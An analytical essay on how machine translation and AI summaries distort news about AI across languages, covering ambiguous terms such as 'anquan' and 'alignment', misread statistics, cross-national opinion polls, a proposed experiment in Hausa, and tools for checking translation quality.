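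Accurate translation matters more when the text is a government's policy. Sheehan (2024) explains in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that the Chinese word "anquan" can refer to the extreme risks that English speakers discuss under "AI safety", to cybersecurity or to the control of politically sensitive content. Some analysts therefore write "safety/security" when the meaning is unclear.

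In July 2024 the Chinese Communist Party's leadership published a plan that mentioned AI "anquan". The official English version calls on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan's more direct translation, "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", sounds more like binding rules. Sheehan used the surrounding text to work out which kind of "anquan" the Party meant. The clause follows items on food and drug safety, biosafety and cybersecurity, and the plan covers AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan concluded that the Party had large-scale threats to the public in mind, though which ones remained unclear.

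A summary would probably keep the clause and drop everything around it. English readers would then read the word "safety" without the evidence for what it means.

Specialists can disagree about what a document means even when they have the full text. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge whose Chinese title uses "anquan" and whose English version refers to "AI safety and security". Scott Singer, a Carnegie researcher, saw it as a sign of surprising agreement between Chinese and Western developers about catastrophic risks. The China Media Project (2025) disagrees, pointing to standards that China's internet regulator issued three months later with input from ten of the signatories. The standards list 31 "anquan" risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Developers must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A set of sample questions marketed as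 a supplement treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

Both sides have evidence. The standards show what companies must do to release a model in China, while Sheehan cites Chinese scientists who have published on catastrophic risk and signed international statements about it. But a headline such as "Chinese AI firms sign safety pledge" conveys only the first meaning to English readers. A Chinese reader of a story about an American "AI safety" law could make the reverse mistake and assume the law deals with censorship.

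The same difficulty arises with Chinese leaders' long-standing call for technology that is "anquan, reliable and controllable". Sheehan took older uses of the slogan to be about national security and China's control over its own AI. When an essay repeated it in 2025, the newsletter *AI Safety in China #20* translated it as "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable" and interpreted it as a possible sign of concern about AI escaping human control. The slogan's meaning may have changed, but no English translation of it could show that.

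### "Alignment" and "hallucination"

In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. The usual Chinese term, "duiqi", also means lining up text along a margin. German "Ausrichtung" can refer to a person's political leanings, so a German reader might take "Ausrichtungstests" to be tests for political bias. Spanish "alineación" also means a football team's lineup and, in much of Latin America, the wheel alignment of a car. A translated report that a new model "failed its alignment tests" could puzzle readers in all three languages.

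Many German texts keep the English word, which avoids a false meaning but doesn't explain the term to a newcomer. A short explanation would solve the problem in any language, although a summarizing model may well cut it because the sentence is complete without it.

Researchers define "hallucination" in different ways, which is a harder problem than translating the word. German has "Halluzination", Spanish has "alucinación" and Chinese has "huanjue", though software sometimes translates the Chinese word back into English as "illusion". *Beware AI's Tall Tales* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a Hong Kong study of Chinese-language use, counts output that contradicts reality or departs from the context. Translation researchers traditionally mean output that is unfaithful to the source text. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) also includes refusing to translate or answering in the wrong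 language.

A translation can carry the word across perfectly without showing which of these the researchers counted, and the choice can change a statistic enormously.

### Where the 60% came from

In November 2026, Taylor Voss reported in *AI Translation Hallucination Hits 60%, Risks Patients*, on the website Auton AI News, that language models hallucinate in translation at rates between 33% and nearly 60%, citing a 2025 study by the Chinese company Alibaba. A reader would naturally conclude that up to six in ten machine translations contain something made up.

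In *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues had four models each translate the same set of about 4 million English sentences into languages including Arabic, Japanese and Portuguese. Three other models picked out possible hallucinations from the resulting 16 million translations. Professional linguists checked these and confirmed 5,435, or about one in 3,000 translations.

Wu and colleagues then had 17 models translate the English sentences from these cases, so the test included only sentences that a model had already failed on. Most of the models hallucinated on 33% to 58% of these sentences, and one small model from ByteDance did so on 84%.

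Failure rates on the Last Translation Benchmark are high because it selects examples that AI systems fail on. A system that makes something up in one of every 1,000 sentences would fail on about 1,000 sentences in a million. If it were tested again on only those 1,000 and repeated its mistakes, its hallucination rate would be 100%, although the system hadn't changed.

The headline could have used much lower figures from the paper. Leading models had a 0% hallucination rate on older tests, so Wu and colleagues wanted a harder one. In the original mass of translations, the rate was highest for texts under 50 characters, at about 0.24%, or one in 400. That rate is still relevant to news because many headlines are that short.

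Wu and colleagues defined hallucinations broadly, counting untranslated text, endless repetition and output in the wrong language along with invented content. More than two thirds of the cases from GPT-4o mini were in the wrong language, such as Chinese instead of Japanese. A Japanese patient would certainly notice a leaflet in Chinese, so the claim in Voss's article that the errors go undetected because the output reads fluently fits invented details better. In one case, a sentence about getting a television box became a Chinese sentence about buying it on Tmall, a shopping site not mentioned in the English.

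The paper didn't test hospital documents either. The article's evidence about patients comes from a separate incident at an American hospital, so the headline combines the paper's number with a danger from that incident.

The danger is real in some languages, though. Wu and colleagues tested only languages with plenty of training text. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) examined language models' translations from languages including Dinka, spoken mainly in South Sudan, and Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad. For medical conversations, a model's output was in many cases entirely invented, sometimes with religious themes or misinformation. Finding these failures did not require a search of 16 million sentences. The evidence supports a headline about patients who speak Dinka much better than one about AI translation in general.

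### "Up from 7 percent"

Rewording everyday language can also change a statistic. In June 2026 the Reuters Institute published its annual survey of how people get news. An English item from the technology site The Decoder reported that 10% of people worldwide used AI chatbots for news every week, "up from 7 percent a year ago". In *Reuters Report Shows Slow Adoption of AI News Chatbots*, the aggregator Ground News listed this item directly above another that credits The Decoder. The second item gives the same 10% but calls it "an increase of 7 per cent in the previous year", which turns the previous year's figure into the size of the increase.

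The first version is correct. The University of Oxford, home of the Reuters Institute, also gives a rise from 7% to 10%. The second version supports at least two other readings:

| Reading | Share a year earlier | Share now | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up from 7% | 7% | 10% | 43% |
| Up by 7%, relative to the earlier share | 9.3% | 10% | 7% |
| Up by 7 percentage points | 3% | 10% | 233% |

The first mistaken reading implies that chatbots have almost stopped gaining news users, while the second implies that their share has more than tripled in a year. A publisher deciding whether to build a chatbot could draw opposite conclusions from the same sentence. "In the previous year" is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the growth happened before the latest year began.

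The second version is probably a machine translation of The Decoder's German edition. In its title, "confidence" remains low, where the English title has "trust", and the German word "Vertrauen" means both. Ground News seems to use translation software elsewhere. Its English text of a French story has a Chinese character in the middle of a sentence, which a human translator would be unlikely to type.

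An ambiguity in German is also a likely cause of the wrong number. "Von" can mean "of" or "from", so "ein Anstieg von 7 Prozent im Vorjahr" can be a rise from 7 percent in the previous year or a rise of 7 percent. A system that chose "of" would produce almost exactly the words on Ground News. This explanation relies on German wording reconstructed from the English. The German editor may instead have made the mistake by writing the unambiguous "um 7 Prozent" (by 7 percent), in which case the system translated the text accurately.

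Either way, the figures 10 and 7 are correct, so software that only compares numbers would find no error. The second version is more accurate than the original item in one detail, because it refers to 10% of "respondents" instead of "people worldwide". The survey was online and covered 48 markets with a little over half of the world's population.

Both versions leave out where the growth happened. Tobitt's *Publishing trends for 2026* points out near the top that chatbot use for news didn't change in the United Kingdom or the United States. An American reader of either version could easily assume that more Americans were getting their news from chatbots.

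### A correction loses its mistake

The New York Times correction about Pierre Poilievre's invented quotation also became AI news in other languages. A Chinese-language site reposted the editors' note as Willison had published it, under a summary labeled as AI-generated. In English, the summary's three main points read roughly as follows:

| AI summary in Chinese, translated | The editors' note |
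|---|---|
| The Times corrected a wrong citation of AI-generated content in a report. | A remark credited to Poilievre was an AI summary of his views, which the AI had presented as a quotation. |
| Reporters should check the accuracy of what AI tools return. | The reporter should have checked what the AI tool returned. |
| The article now accurately quotes Mr. Poilievre's April speech. | The article now accurately quotes the April speech, in which he didn't call politicians who switched parties turncoats. |

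The first point is subtly wrong about the event. The Chinese verb "yinyong" can mean either "cite" or "quote", so a reader could think the Times had used AI-generated material and credited it incorrectly. The summary never explains that the newspaper had attributed invented words to a politician.

The second point turns an admission of fault into general advice, partly because of Chinese grammar. Chinese nouns don't need a plural and verbs don't change for tense, so "jizhe ying jiancha" can mean "the reporter should check" or "reporters should check". Adding one character to make "ben ying", or "should have", would imply that the person didn't check. The summary leaves this character out, so readers can't tell that anyone made a mistake.

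The third point is accurate, but it names Poilievre without saying who he is or what he has to do with the mistake. The summary leaves out the denial about "turncoats", the part that matters most to him. On a strict count, the note supports two of the three statements and the first is arguable, so the summary would get a decent score for faithfulness even though a Chinese reader would not learn the main fact from it.

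The note in this version was only four sentences long and appeared in English on the same page. Cutting it to three points saved almost no reading time, although readers who don't know English could read only the summary.

### People drop conditions too

Software is not to blame for all of this. Slator's *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation*, a trade-press report from the year before Voss's article, gives the same range of 33% to nearly 60%. It says that Wu and colleagues designed the test to stress models, but not that they built it from known failures. It also describes one of their two classes of hallucination as "adding or omitting content", when the class covers additions and repetition.

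The paper itself encourages the mistake. It says the rates for its selected sentences confirm that hallucination "remains a pervasive issue", but doesn't repeat there how unusual those sentences were. A 2014 study by Sumner and colleagues found a similar pattern in health news, where stories were far more likely to exaggerate research when the university's press release had already done so.

The Decoder, a site that advertises its news as "Curated by Humans", gives a misleading statistic in the key points of its article *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. They say that 44% of active users trust AI-generated news but "only 4 percent regularly click through to original sources". Readers would take this to mean 4% of users, but according to the article's main text, it is 4% of all respondents in 27 markets, most of whom don't use chatbots for news at all. If everyone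 who clicks through were among the 10% who use chatbots for news each week, they would make up 40% of those users. The true share is uncertain, because the two figures cover different sets of countries and occasional users may click through too, but it must be well above 4%.

These individual cases can't show whether people or models drop conditions more often in AI coverage. In medicine, Peters and Chin-Yee found that experts kept the limits of a finding much better than models did, but those experts were writing for doctors. Reporters who write about AI for a general audience may do worse.

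### A forecast in one line

Forecasts about AI are especially easy to distort because they consist almost entirely of conditions. The following forecast is an illustration, not a documented error. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%. This would be a rapid acceleration in AI progress, ending in AI better than any human expert. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040.

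A phone alert might shorten this to "AI could surpass all human experts before 2029, researcher says". That is true, but it would also be true if Erdil had put the probability at 1% or 90%. Another alert might say "Full automation not expected until 2040". Erdil sounds alarmed in the first alert and relaxed in the second.

The second alert also presents a median as a predicted date. A median of 2040 means that Erdil thinks full automation is about as likely to come before 2040 as after. A translation that replaces "median" with "average" changes the claim again. Suppose a forecaster thinks five dates are equally likely: 2028, 2034, 2040, 2060 and 2100. The median is the middle date, 2040, but the average is about 2052 because the latest dates pull it up.

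The choice of preposition can also change a forecast's deadline. "Before 2029" ends with December 2028, while "by 2029" may include another year, and German "bis 2029" often does. A summary could also merge the two events into "a 20% chance of full automation before 2029", which Erdil didn't say, even though both numbers match the original. If a headline writer then took the plural from the debate's title, one person's estimate would become "AI researchers expect".

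A slightly longer line can avoid most of this: "Ege Erdil sees a one-in-five chance of an AI intelligence explosion before 2029, but even odds that full automation comes after 2040." At 22 words, it would fit at the top of an article but probably not on a phone's lock screen.

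## What readers outside English come to believe about AI

Suppose a reader in Mombasa comes to believe, from news in Swahili, that AI will replace nurses within a few years. To blame software for this belief, we need evidence of each of four things. The reader must have come across news about AI that software had translated, summarized or turned into an answer. The software must have distorted that news in a consistent direction. The reader must not have noticed the distortion, and it must have changed the reader's mind.

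### How many people meet processed news

About one person in ten gets news from a chatbot every week, and that share is growing. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) traces most of the growth to parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and southern and eastern Europe. Only 1% of respondents say AI is their main source of news.

Among people who use chatbots for news, 33% say one reason is to translate it into their preferred language, which would be roughly 3% of all respondents. Chatbot use is also more common among the heaviest news consumers (18%) than among people who get news once a day (7%). People who read that much news have more chances to see a better version of a distorted story.

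Many more people see AI-written text without asking for it. *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2026) surveyed people in nine countries, six of which are not English-speaking (Argentina, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan and Norway). *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that, in the week before the survey, 57% of respondents had seen or used AI-generated answers or summaries in a search engine, and 20% had seen a bullet-point AI summary of news.

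These figures cover every topic, and only a small part of what people saw will have been about AI. They also miss a lot of translation, because people can't report machine translations they don't know about, such as an English agency story that a journalist at a Jakarta newspaper ran through DeepL. The main languages of the nine countries all have more training text than Hausa, so this survey measures exposure where translation errors are probably least common.

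Readers could protect themselves by opening the original report. Tobitt reports that 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they often click through, ranging from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea, though people may overstate such habits. Chatbot users are also more likely than search or social media users to say they click to verify the news, which suggests some healthy doubt. But if the original is in English, readers who aren't comfortable in the language may end up relying on another machine translation.

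Trust in news from chatbots is low overall, at 20% in the Reuters Institute's global survey and 6% in the United Kingdom. Globally, 44% of chatbot users trust it, compared with 17% of everyone else. In Simon's nine-country survey, 72% of those who had used AI for news trusted it. The two surveys cover different countries and define users differently, so the difference between 44% and 72% doesn't necessarily mean that trust has risen.

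This link between trust and use makes comparisons of users with non-users hard to interpret. If people who get news from chatbots think better of AI than non-users do, using chatbots may have improved their opinion, or they may have started using them because they already thought well of AI.

### Errors that cancel out and errors that add up

Some errors make AI sound more powerful than the original report did, and others make it sound less so. If the two kinds are equally common and equally strong, they mostly cancel out in a country's average opinion. Suppose each story also has a small push in one direction. Then the average shift across n stories is roughly:

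Average shift = consistent push ± (typical random error ÷ √n)

Readers might rate, from 0 to 100, how likely AI is to do most office work by 2040. If 100 stories each move their readers' estimates by 5 points, up or down at random, the average moves by only about 0.5 points (5 ÷ √100). If each story also raises its readers' estimates by 2 points, that adds 2 points to the average however many stories there are.

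The n in this formula is the number of independent errors, not readers. When a million people read the same mistranslated story, they all get the same error, so the errors don't cancel out. Human translators at different newspapers usually make different mistakes, but if one system translates most of the news about AI in a language, it can repeat the same mistake every time a term comes up.

Random errors can also do some harm. Suppose 30% of a country's people are worried about AI, and confusing news changes the minds of 10% of the worried and 10% of the unworried. The share of worried people rises to 34% (27 + 7), because there were more unworried people to change. Random changes like these pull a percentage toward 50%, and a pollster could mistake the shift for a trend.

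The best evidence that models' errors lean in one direction concerns certainty. In tests by Belem and colleagues, models strengthened scientific claims more often than they weakened them, and in tests by Peters and Chin-Yee, several models broadened limited findings. Both studies used English and neither was about AI news, but nothing suggests that reports about AI would be less prone to these errors.

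A model that makes AI news sound more certain won't necessarily make readers more worried, because it can drop "may" from "AI may speed up cancer research" as well as from "AI may eliminate these jobs". Readers of both would end up with stronger hopes and stronger fears. Which grows more would depend on the mix of stories, which differs between countries. A global average would hide these differences. It would also hide the effect of errors tied to a particular word, which could push two groups of readers in different directions. For example, Chinese readers who take "AI safety" to include censorship might become warier of safety laws, while English readers might think better of a Chinese pledge than its signatories' domestic rules justify.

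### The museum experiment

In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment at Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C., that tested whether people notice translation errors. They asked 452 visitors to help a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost. In each of four rounds, a visitor read a short Spanish message about a place in the museum along with an English translation. The visitor judged the translation, chose which of two pictures showed the place and rated their confidence in the choice. The screen then showed whether the choice was right.

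The translations in the second and third rounds contained errors. Each visitor saw one of three kinds of error: clumsy English that didn't affect the choice, a wrong meaning that didn't affect it, or a wrong meaning that pointed to the wrong picture. In one message, the woman wrote "Pisé letras y señales de muchos idiomas", meaning she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages. The English translation was "Write letters and signs of many languages." The right picture showed a floor covered in characters, and the wrong one showed sticky notes on a wall where visitors had written words.

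The 36 visitors with good Spanish noticed all three kinds of error. The 353 with some Spanish noticed the clumsy English but not the wrong meanings. The 63 with no Spanish didn't rate any of the faulty translations as significantly worse than the correct ones. They even missed sentences such as "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase", although native English speakers had found this kind of English clumsy in an earlier test.

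Visitors without good Spanish also chose the wrong picture more often when the translation pointed to it. In the statistical model, the odds of a right choice were about a ninth of those with a correct translation, which would lower a 90% success rate to about 50%. The kind of error made no significant difference to visitors' confidence. After being misled, visitors were more likely to say they had compared the Spanish with the English, but this didn't help those who couldn't read Spanish.

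Xiao and colleagues conclude that people relied on bad translations because they had no way to assess them, not because they believed they were correct. General advice to be skeptical won't help a news reader who can't tell which sentence to doubt. Seeing the consequences of an error made visitors slightly less willing to use the translator again (2.90 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.00 after harmless errors of meaning), but newspaper readers rarely get such feedback.

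In some ways the task was harder than reading news. The messages were single sentences, with no surrounding story to expose a mistake, and Xiao and colleagues had chosen and sometimes provoked the errors. In other ways it was easier, because the visitors saw the original next to the translation and had to judge the translation's quality. A group of 36 is too small to show that good Spanish protects people completely. The experiment is fairly strong evidence that people often miss errors of meaning in a language they don't know, but it tested finding a place in a museum, not forming an opinion about AI.

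### Two polls in one week

In September 2026, Pew Research Center and Gallup, two American polling organizations, published surveys of 37 countries within a week of each other. Pew's report had a gloomy headline, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026). Gallup's headline was *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026). The market research company Ipsos had published a third survey in June.

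| Pollster | Countries | What people could express | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 37 | More concern than excitement, more excitement than concern, or both equally | Medians across countries: 37% more concerned, 41% equally |
| Gallup | 37 | Positive or negative feelings | Positive feelings more common in 34 countries |
| Ipsos | 32 | Excitement and nervousness | The two are nearly equal |

In Pew's survey, Israel was the only country where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned about AI, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). Chalfant's *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (2026) reports that in 25 countries in Gallup's survey, most adults who had heard of AI said it would improve their daily lives.

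Both results can be true, because someone who likes using AI but worries about losing a job to it could report positive feelings to Gallup and tell Pew that concern outweighs excitement. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) notes that often the same people feel both. Among people under 35, Ipsos (2026) found that 56% were excited and 52% nervous, which adds up to 108%, so at least 8% were both.

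A reader who sees only one of these surveys, in a one-line alert, will therefore conclude either that the world fears AI or that it welcomes AI. Even the English coverage overstates Pew's finding. TechSpot's headline said "most of the world" expects fewer jobs, but the median for that answer was 46%, and another 25% weren't sure. It would be accurate to say that in 34 countries, people who expected fewer jobs outnumbered those who expected more.

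A country can also look more or less worried about AI depending on the question. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries and found that only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI. A year later, 76% of South Koreans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and no country in the survey had a higher share. Opinion may have changed in between, but the questions were different enough that the figures don't conflict.

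### Whether a translated questionnaire changes the answers

The wording of a survey question can affect the answers even when everyone speaks the same language. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of Americans' views on AI. When a survey offered a middle answer, many people chose it, and fewer expressed a positive view. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 37% chose the middle answer and 9% were more excited than concerned. All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones, though the size of the gap varied with the wording.

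Translating a questionnaire changes the wording for everyone in a country at once. "Concerned" looks like French "concerné", which means "affected". "Excited" could become German "aufgeregt", which often means nervous, so a question meant to measure hope would partly measure worry. It could also become "begeistert", which is closer to "thrilled", and fewer people might agree with the stronger word. Even a careful translator can't always find a word of exactly the same strength. Professional pollsters check for such problems, and these examples don't show that any of the three made such mistakes.

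One way to measure the effect of a questionnaire's language is to randomly give bilingual people either the French or the English version. Any average difference between the two groups would come from the language. But bilingual people aren't typical of their countries, and the difference might be larger or smaller among people who know only one of the languages.

Trends within a country mostly avoid this problem if the question stays the same, because an awkward translation would affect each year's answers similarly. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce jobs rose by 7 percentage points in two years, according to TechSpot, and wording can't explain that rise. Comparing Pew's medians between years is less reliable because the second survey covered 12 more countries. The median share of people who were more concerned than excited was 34% in 2025 and 37% in 2026.

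### Other reasons why countries differ

Worry about AI tracks national income more closely than language. Lippert reports that concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries. The research company Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries and also found the most pessimism in advanced economies, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. Gallup found that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, which it calls the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). TechSpot suggests this is because people in rich countries have more office jobs to lose.

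Translation can't be the main cause of the large differences in what people expect from AI between countries that share a language. In Pew's survey, 76% of Australians and 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, but only 26% of Nigerians did, and slightly more (27%) expected it to create jobs. All three countries have large English-language media, although many Nigerians get news in Hausa, Yoruba or Igbo. South Koreans, who mostly read news in Korean, gave the same answer as Australians.

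The effect of income on how much people worry about AI could easily be mistaken for an effect of translation quality. Rich countries tend to have languages with plenty of training text, such as German and Japanese, and poor countries often have languages that software translates badly. A chart would probably show that people worry more where translations are better, but this would not mean that bad translation makes people optimistic.

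Part of the gap also comes from uncertainty rather than optimism. In many middle-income countries, richer and better-educated people were more likely to expect job losses, largely because others were more often unsure. In 2025, Pew Research Center found that people in many countries who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be mainly excited about it. But TechSpot reports that in 2026, people with high awareness of AI were more worried about jobs. So the effect of news, translated or not, may depend on which part of AI it covers.

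Trust in government could matter too. A median of 55% of people in Pew's 2025 survey trusted their own country to regulate AI and 53% trusted the European Union, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). But 48% had little or no trust in the United States to regulate it, and 60% had little or no trust in China. People who trust their regulators may worry less, but optimism about AI could also make people more trusting, and national averages can't separate these explanations. A strong local technology industry might explain why South Koreans weren't very concerned about AI overall even though they expected it to cut jobs. Israel, the only country where excitement outweighed concern, also has a large technology sector, but two countries are too few to test the idea.

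Domestic journalism is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because it reaches people in the same way as translated news, often in the same article. A newspaper that translates every story about AI layoffs and none about AI in medicine can worry its readers even if every translation is accurate. Comparing the tone of AI coverage in Korean and English would therefore mix up the effects of editors' choices with those of translation software. Researchers could separate them by comparing each translated story with its original.

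Comparing language groups within one country removes some of these rival explanations. Swiss speakers of German, French and Italian read different newspapers but share a national government and much of an economy, so differences in their views are less likely to come from income or trust in the state. A better comparison could use the launch of a translation service, tracking changes in opinion among Nikkei Asia subscribers who gained an automatic translation and those who didn't. But people who already subscribe to an English-language magazine may not need the translations.

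Global opinion doesn't seem to have moved much as AI use has spread. Ipsos reports that attitudes have changed little since a jump between its 2022 and 2023 surveys. Meanwhile, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) put weekly use of generative AI in six countries at 18% in 2024, and by 2026 it had reached 51%. If AI-processed news had a strong effect in one direction everywhere, the averages should have begun to show it. But it could have opposite effects in different languages, or a small effect that other news has offset, and Pew found concern growing in some places.

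### An experiment that would measure the effect

A national poll is too blunt to find an effect of a plausible size. Suppose half of a country's adults read processed news about AI, 20% of the stories they read sound too certain, 90% of readers don't notice, and such a story raises a reader's estimate of some risk by 5 points out of 100. If each person reads one story, the national average rises by:

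0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 5 = 0.45 points

People's answers to such questions might typically differ from the average by 25 points. A poll of 1,000 people would then have a margin of error of about 1.5 points, more than three times the effect. These inputs are invented, though they are roughly in line with the evidence on exposure and noticing. Months of reading could produce a much larger effect.

Experiments with AI fact-checks have shown that people follow a chatbot's verdict on a headline. Unlike a verdict, a "may" left out of a translation or summary is invisible to readers. To measure the effect of translation and summarizing, researchers would have to randomly assign people different versions of the same story.

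Researchers could start with 40 English news stories about AI that contain clear conditions, such as a forecast with a probability or a test result from one group of patients. Each story would appear in Hausa in four versions: a full professional translation, a full machine translation, a short summary by a professional and an AI summary of the same length. Any short text leaves things out, so without the human summary the researchers might blame the software for effects that come from brevity. A fifth group would read about something else, to show how much AI news of any kind changes opinions.

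The machine translations should come from systems that publishers use, and the researchers should not add errors to them. Before the experiment, bilingual annotators would mark every lost hedge, dropped condition and wrong term. The researchers could then check whether beliefs shift more after stories with lost hedges, which would be much better evidence than an overall difference between groups. Using many stories matters as much as using many readers, because with only a few stories, one bad translation could decide the result.

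Readers would get ten of the stories over several weeks, as an ordinary newsletter. Unlike the museum visitors, they wouldn't have to judge the translations as they read. Before the first story and a week after the last, they would answer the same questions about how likely they think certain developments are, how sure the experts in the stories were, and how hopeful and worried they feel about AI. After the second round of questions, the researchers would ask whether anything had seemed wrong and explain the errors. Everyone would answer in Hausa, so the questionnaire's wording couldn't cause a difference between the groups.

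The number of people needed in each group for a good chance (80%) of detecting a real difference is about:

People per group = 16 × (typical variation ÷ difference to detect)²

Each group needs 2,500 people to detect a 2-point difference when answers vary by 25. Asking everyone the same questions beforehand reduces that number, because the researchers can allow for where each person started. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, the number needed falls by 64%, to 900 people per group or 4,500 in all. Detecting a 1-point difference would take four times as many.

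Repeating the experiment in Spanish would help show whether translation quality matters. If machine translations shifted beliefs in Hausa but not in Spanish, translation errors would be the likely cause. If the AI summaries had the same effect in both languages, the more likely cause would be the way models summarize.

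## Checks that catch the errors, and rules that require them

Few readers can spot a mistranslation from a language they don't know, so someone has to catch it before publication. Journalists have their own checks, developers offer software that looks for errors, and some laws and press codes require review or a label.

### What journalists do

*‘It’s like talking about how I use a pencil’* (Nurminen and Havumetsä, 2026) examines how Finnish journalists use machine translation at work. A survey in spring 2024 drew 68 usable responses. Of those respondents, 62 used machine translation, about a third of them at least a few times a week. The researchers also interviewed ten journalists, one in October 2023 and nine in June 2024.

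In the survey, 90% of respondents agreed that machine translation may distort the meaning of a text. 72% said they would base a news story on a machine translation only if they had at least a fairly good command of the original language, and 18% said they never would. They may be less strict in practice. For each of the most common languages except English and Swedish, more respondents had used machine translation than could read the language, though some may only have wanted the gist of background material.

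To check a translation, the journalists run the text through a second tool, translate it into more than one language, use dictionaries, ask colleagues who know the language, or look for another source that confirms the information. Some translate into English rather than Finnish because they find the English better. These checks can miss errors. Both tools can turn the French minister's "demandons" into "demand", and going through English can make a free press sound like a free newspaper. A second source may confirm that the minister wants an inquiry but not the minister's wording.

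Journalists can use machine translation to check a news report. One interviewee read an English report about an event in Russia, then machine-translated a Russian account to see whether the report was right. The same journalist said that if a crucial sentence was still unclear after every check, "I just won't do the story."

The study is small, covers one country and relies on volunteers describing their own habits. It didn't test whether their checks catch errors. Almost all the volunteers used tools such as Google Translate or DeepL, and only 10% used a language model to translate, so habits have probably changed since.

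### Correcting the draft by hand

Le Monde and similar publishers rely on human post-editing to check machine translations. *LocQE* (2026) compares raw machine translations with the final post-edited versions from one company's localization work, which adapts products for other countries. Annotators preferred the post-edited version 61% of the time and the unedited one 14% of the time.

Automatic scores can exaggerate the benefit. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) used GPT-4.1 mini to look for errors in the WMT26 translations. The model compared each translation with the source text for accuracy, but judged fluency and consistent naming from the translation alone. It caught some serious mistakes. One German translation of a Czech story about a workshop that made iron files had turned the tradition of file-making into a tradition of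 pilgrims.

The software ranked post-edited translations highest, with an average rank of 1.3, and human translations from scratch in the middle, with an average of 13.3. Only two language pairs, Czech into German and Czech into Vietnamese, included both kinds. In each, the software ranked the post-edited translation first and the one from scratch fifteenth.

Kim and colleagues suggested that the post-edited translations might really be more polished, or that the software might favor translations that stay close to the structure of the source text, as post-edited ones often do. They couldn't tell which, because WMT hadn't yet released its human judgments. Those judgments are now out, and Kanojia and colleagues found that people ranked translation from scratch above post-editing. This favors the second explanation but doesn't prove it, because the human and automatic rankings cover partly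 different languages. Even so, a publisher shouldn't choose between the two methods by automatic score.

In the human judgments, about 20% of the marks on post-edited text were insertion points, which annotators can use where something is missing, compared with 8% of those on translations from scratch. An editor who works from a smooth draft may not notice that a phrase from the original is missing, although some of these marks could just be for missing commas.

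### Scores that decide what an editor sees

Quality estimation software predicts how good a translation is without a human translation to compare it with. A publisher could set a minimum score, publish whatever passes and send the rest to an editor.

Evaluation software is good at ranking whole translation systems. In WMT26 results that Tencent reproduces in *Hy-MT3*, the best evaluators reached about 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But an editor needs to know about individual passages. When evaluators scored different translations of the same passage, the differences between their scores correlated with the differences between human judges' scores at 0.74 at most. COMETKiwi, an older specialized system, scored 0.43.

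A poor automatic evaluator can favor worse translations. Kanojia and colleagues used several automatic scores, including MetricX, to choose among translations. On average, MetricX rated translations by TranslateGemma, an openly available model, above those by six other model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But human judges gave the selected TranslateGemma translations an average of 54 out of 100, and the selected Gemini ones 81.

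WMT26 also introduced the task of identifying which translated passages a newsroom could publish without further work. WMT (2026) counts a passage as error-free if human judges give it at least 85 points and mark no errors. But people rarely agree on which passages meet this standard. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) compared annotators who had independently marked the same translations. The annotators' agreement on error-free passages was 0.10, where 1 would mean that they chose the same ones. The passages were long, and annotators differed over minor flaws.

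Omissions are a more serious problem for news. On the same scale, people agreed with each other about omissions at 0.36, while four language models agreed with people at 0.06 to 0.30. At least 80% of the positions the models gave for errors didn't match the words they had quoted, so a tool that relied on those positions would highlight the wrong part of the sentence. Almaghout and colleagues solved this by having software search for the quoted words.

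*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) reports that software for correcting errors automatically struggled to make only the necessary changes, even with information about where the errors were.

### Alarms for critical errors

An editor may care less about a score than about a warning that the meaning has changed. Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026), in *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, tested models that read an English sentence with its German translation and answer whether the translation has a critical error. They then trained some of the models on about 170,000 examples. These are the results for GPT-4o mini on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance:

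| Test set | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| SynCED-EnDe 2025 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| WMT-22 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| WMT-21 | 0.30 | 0.51 |

The WMT-22 set had 951 critical errors among 17,280 translations. The published scores imply that the untrained model caught more than nine in ten of them but raised roughly 3,600 alarms, of which only about 900 were real. An editor may soon ignore every alarm if three out of four are false. Training removed most of the false alarms.

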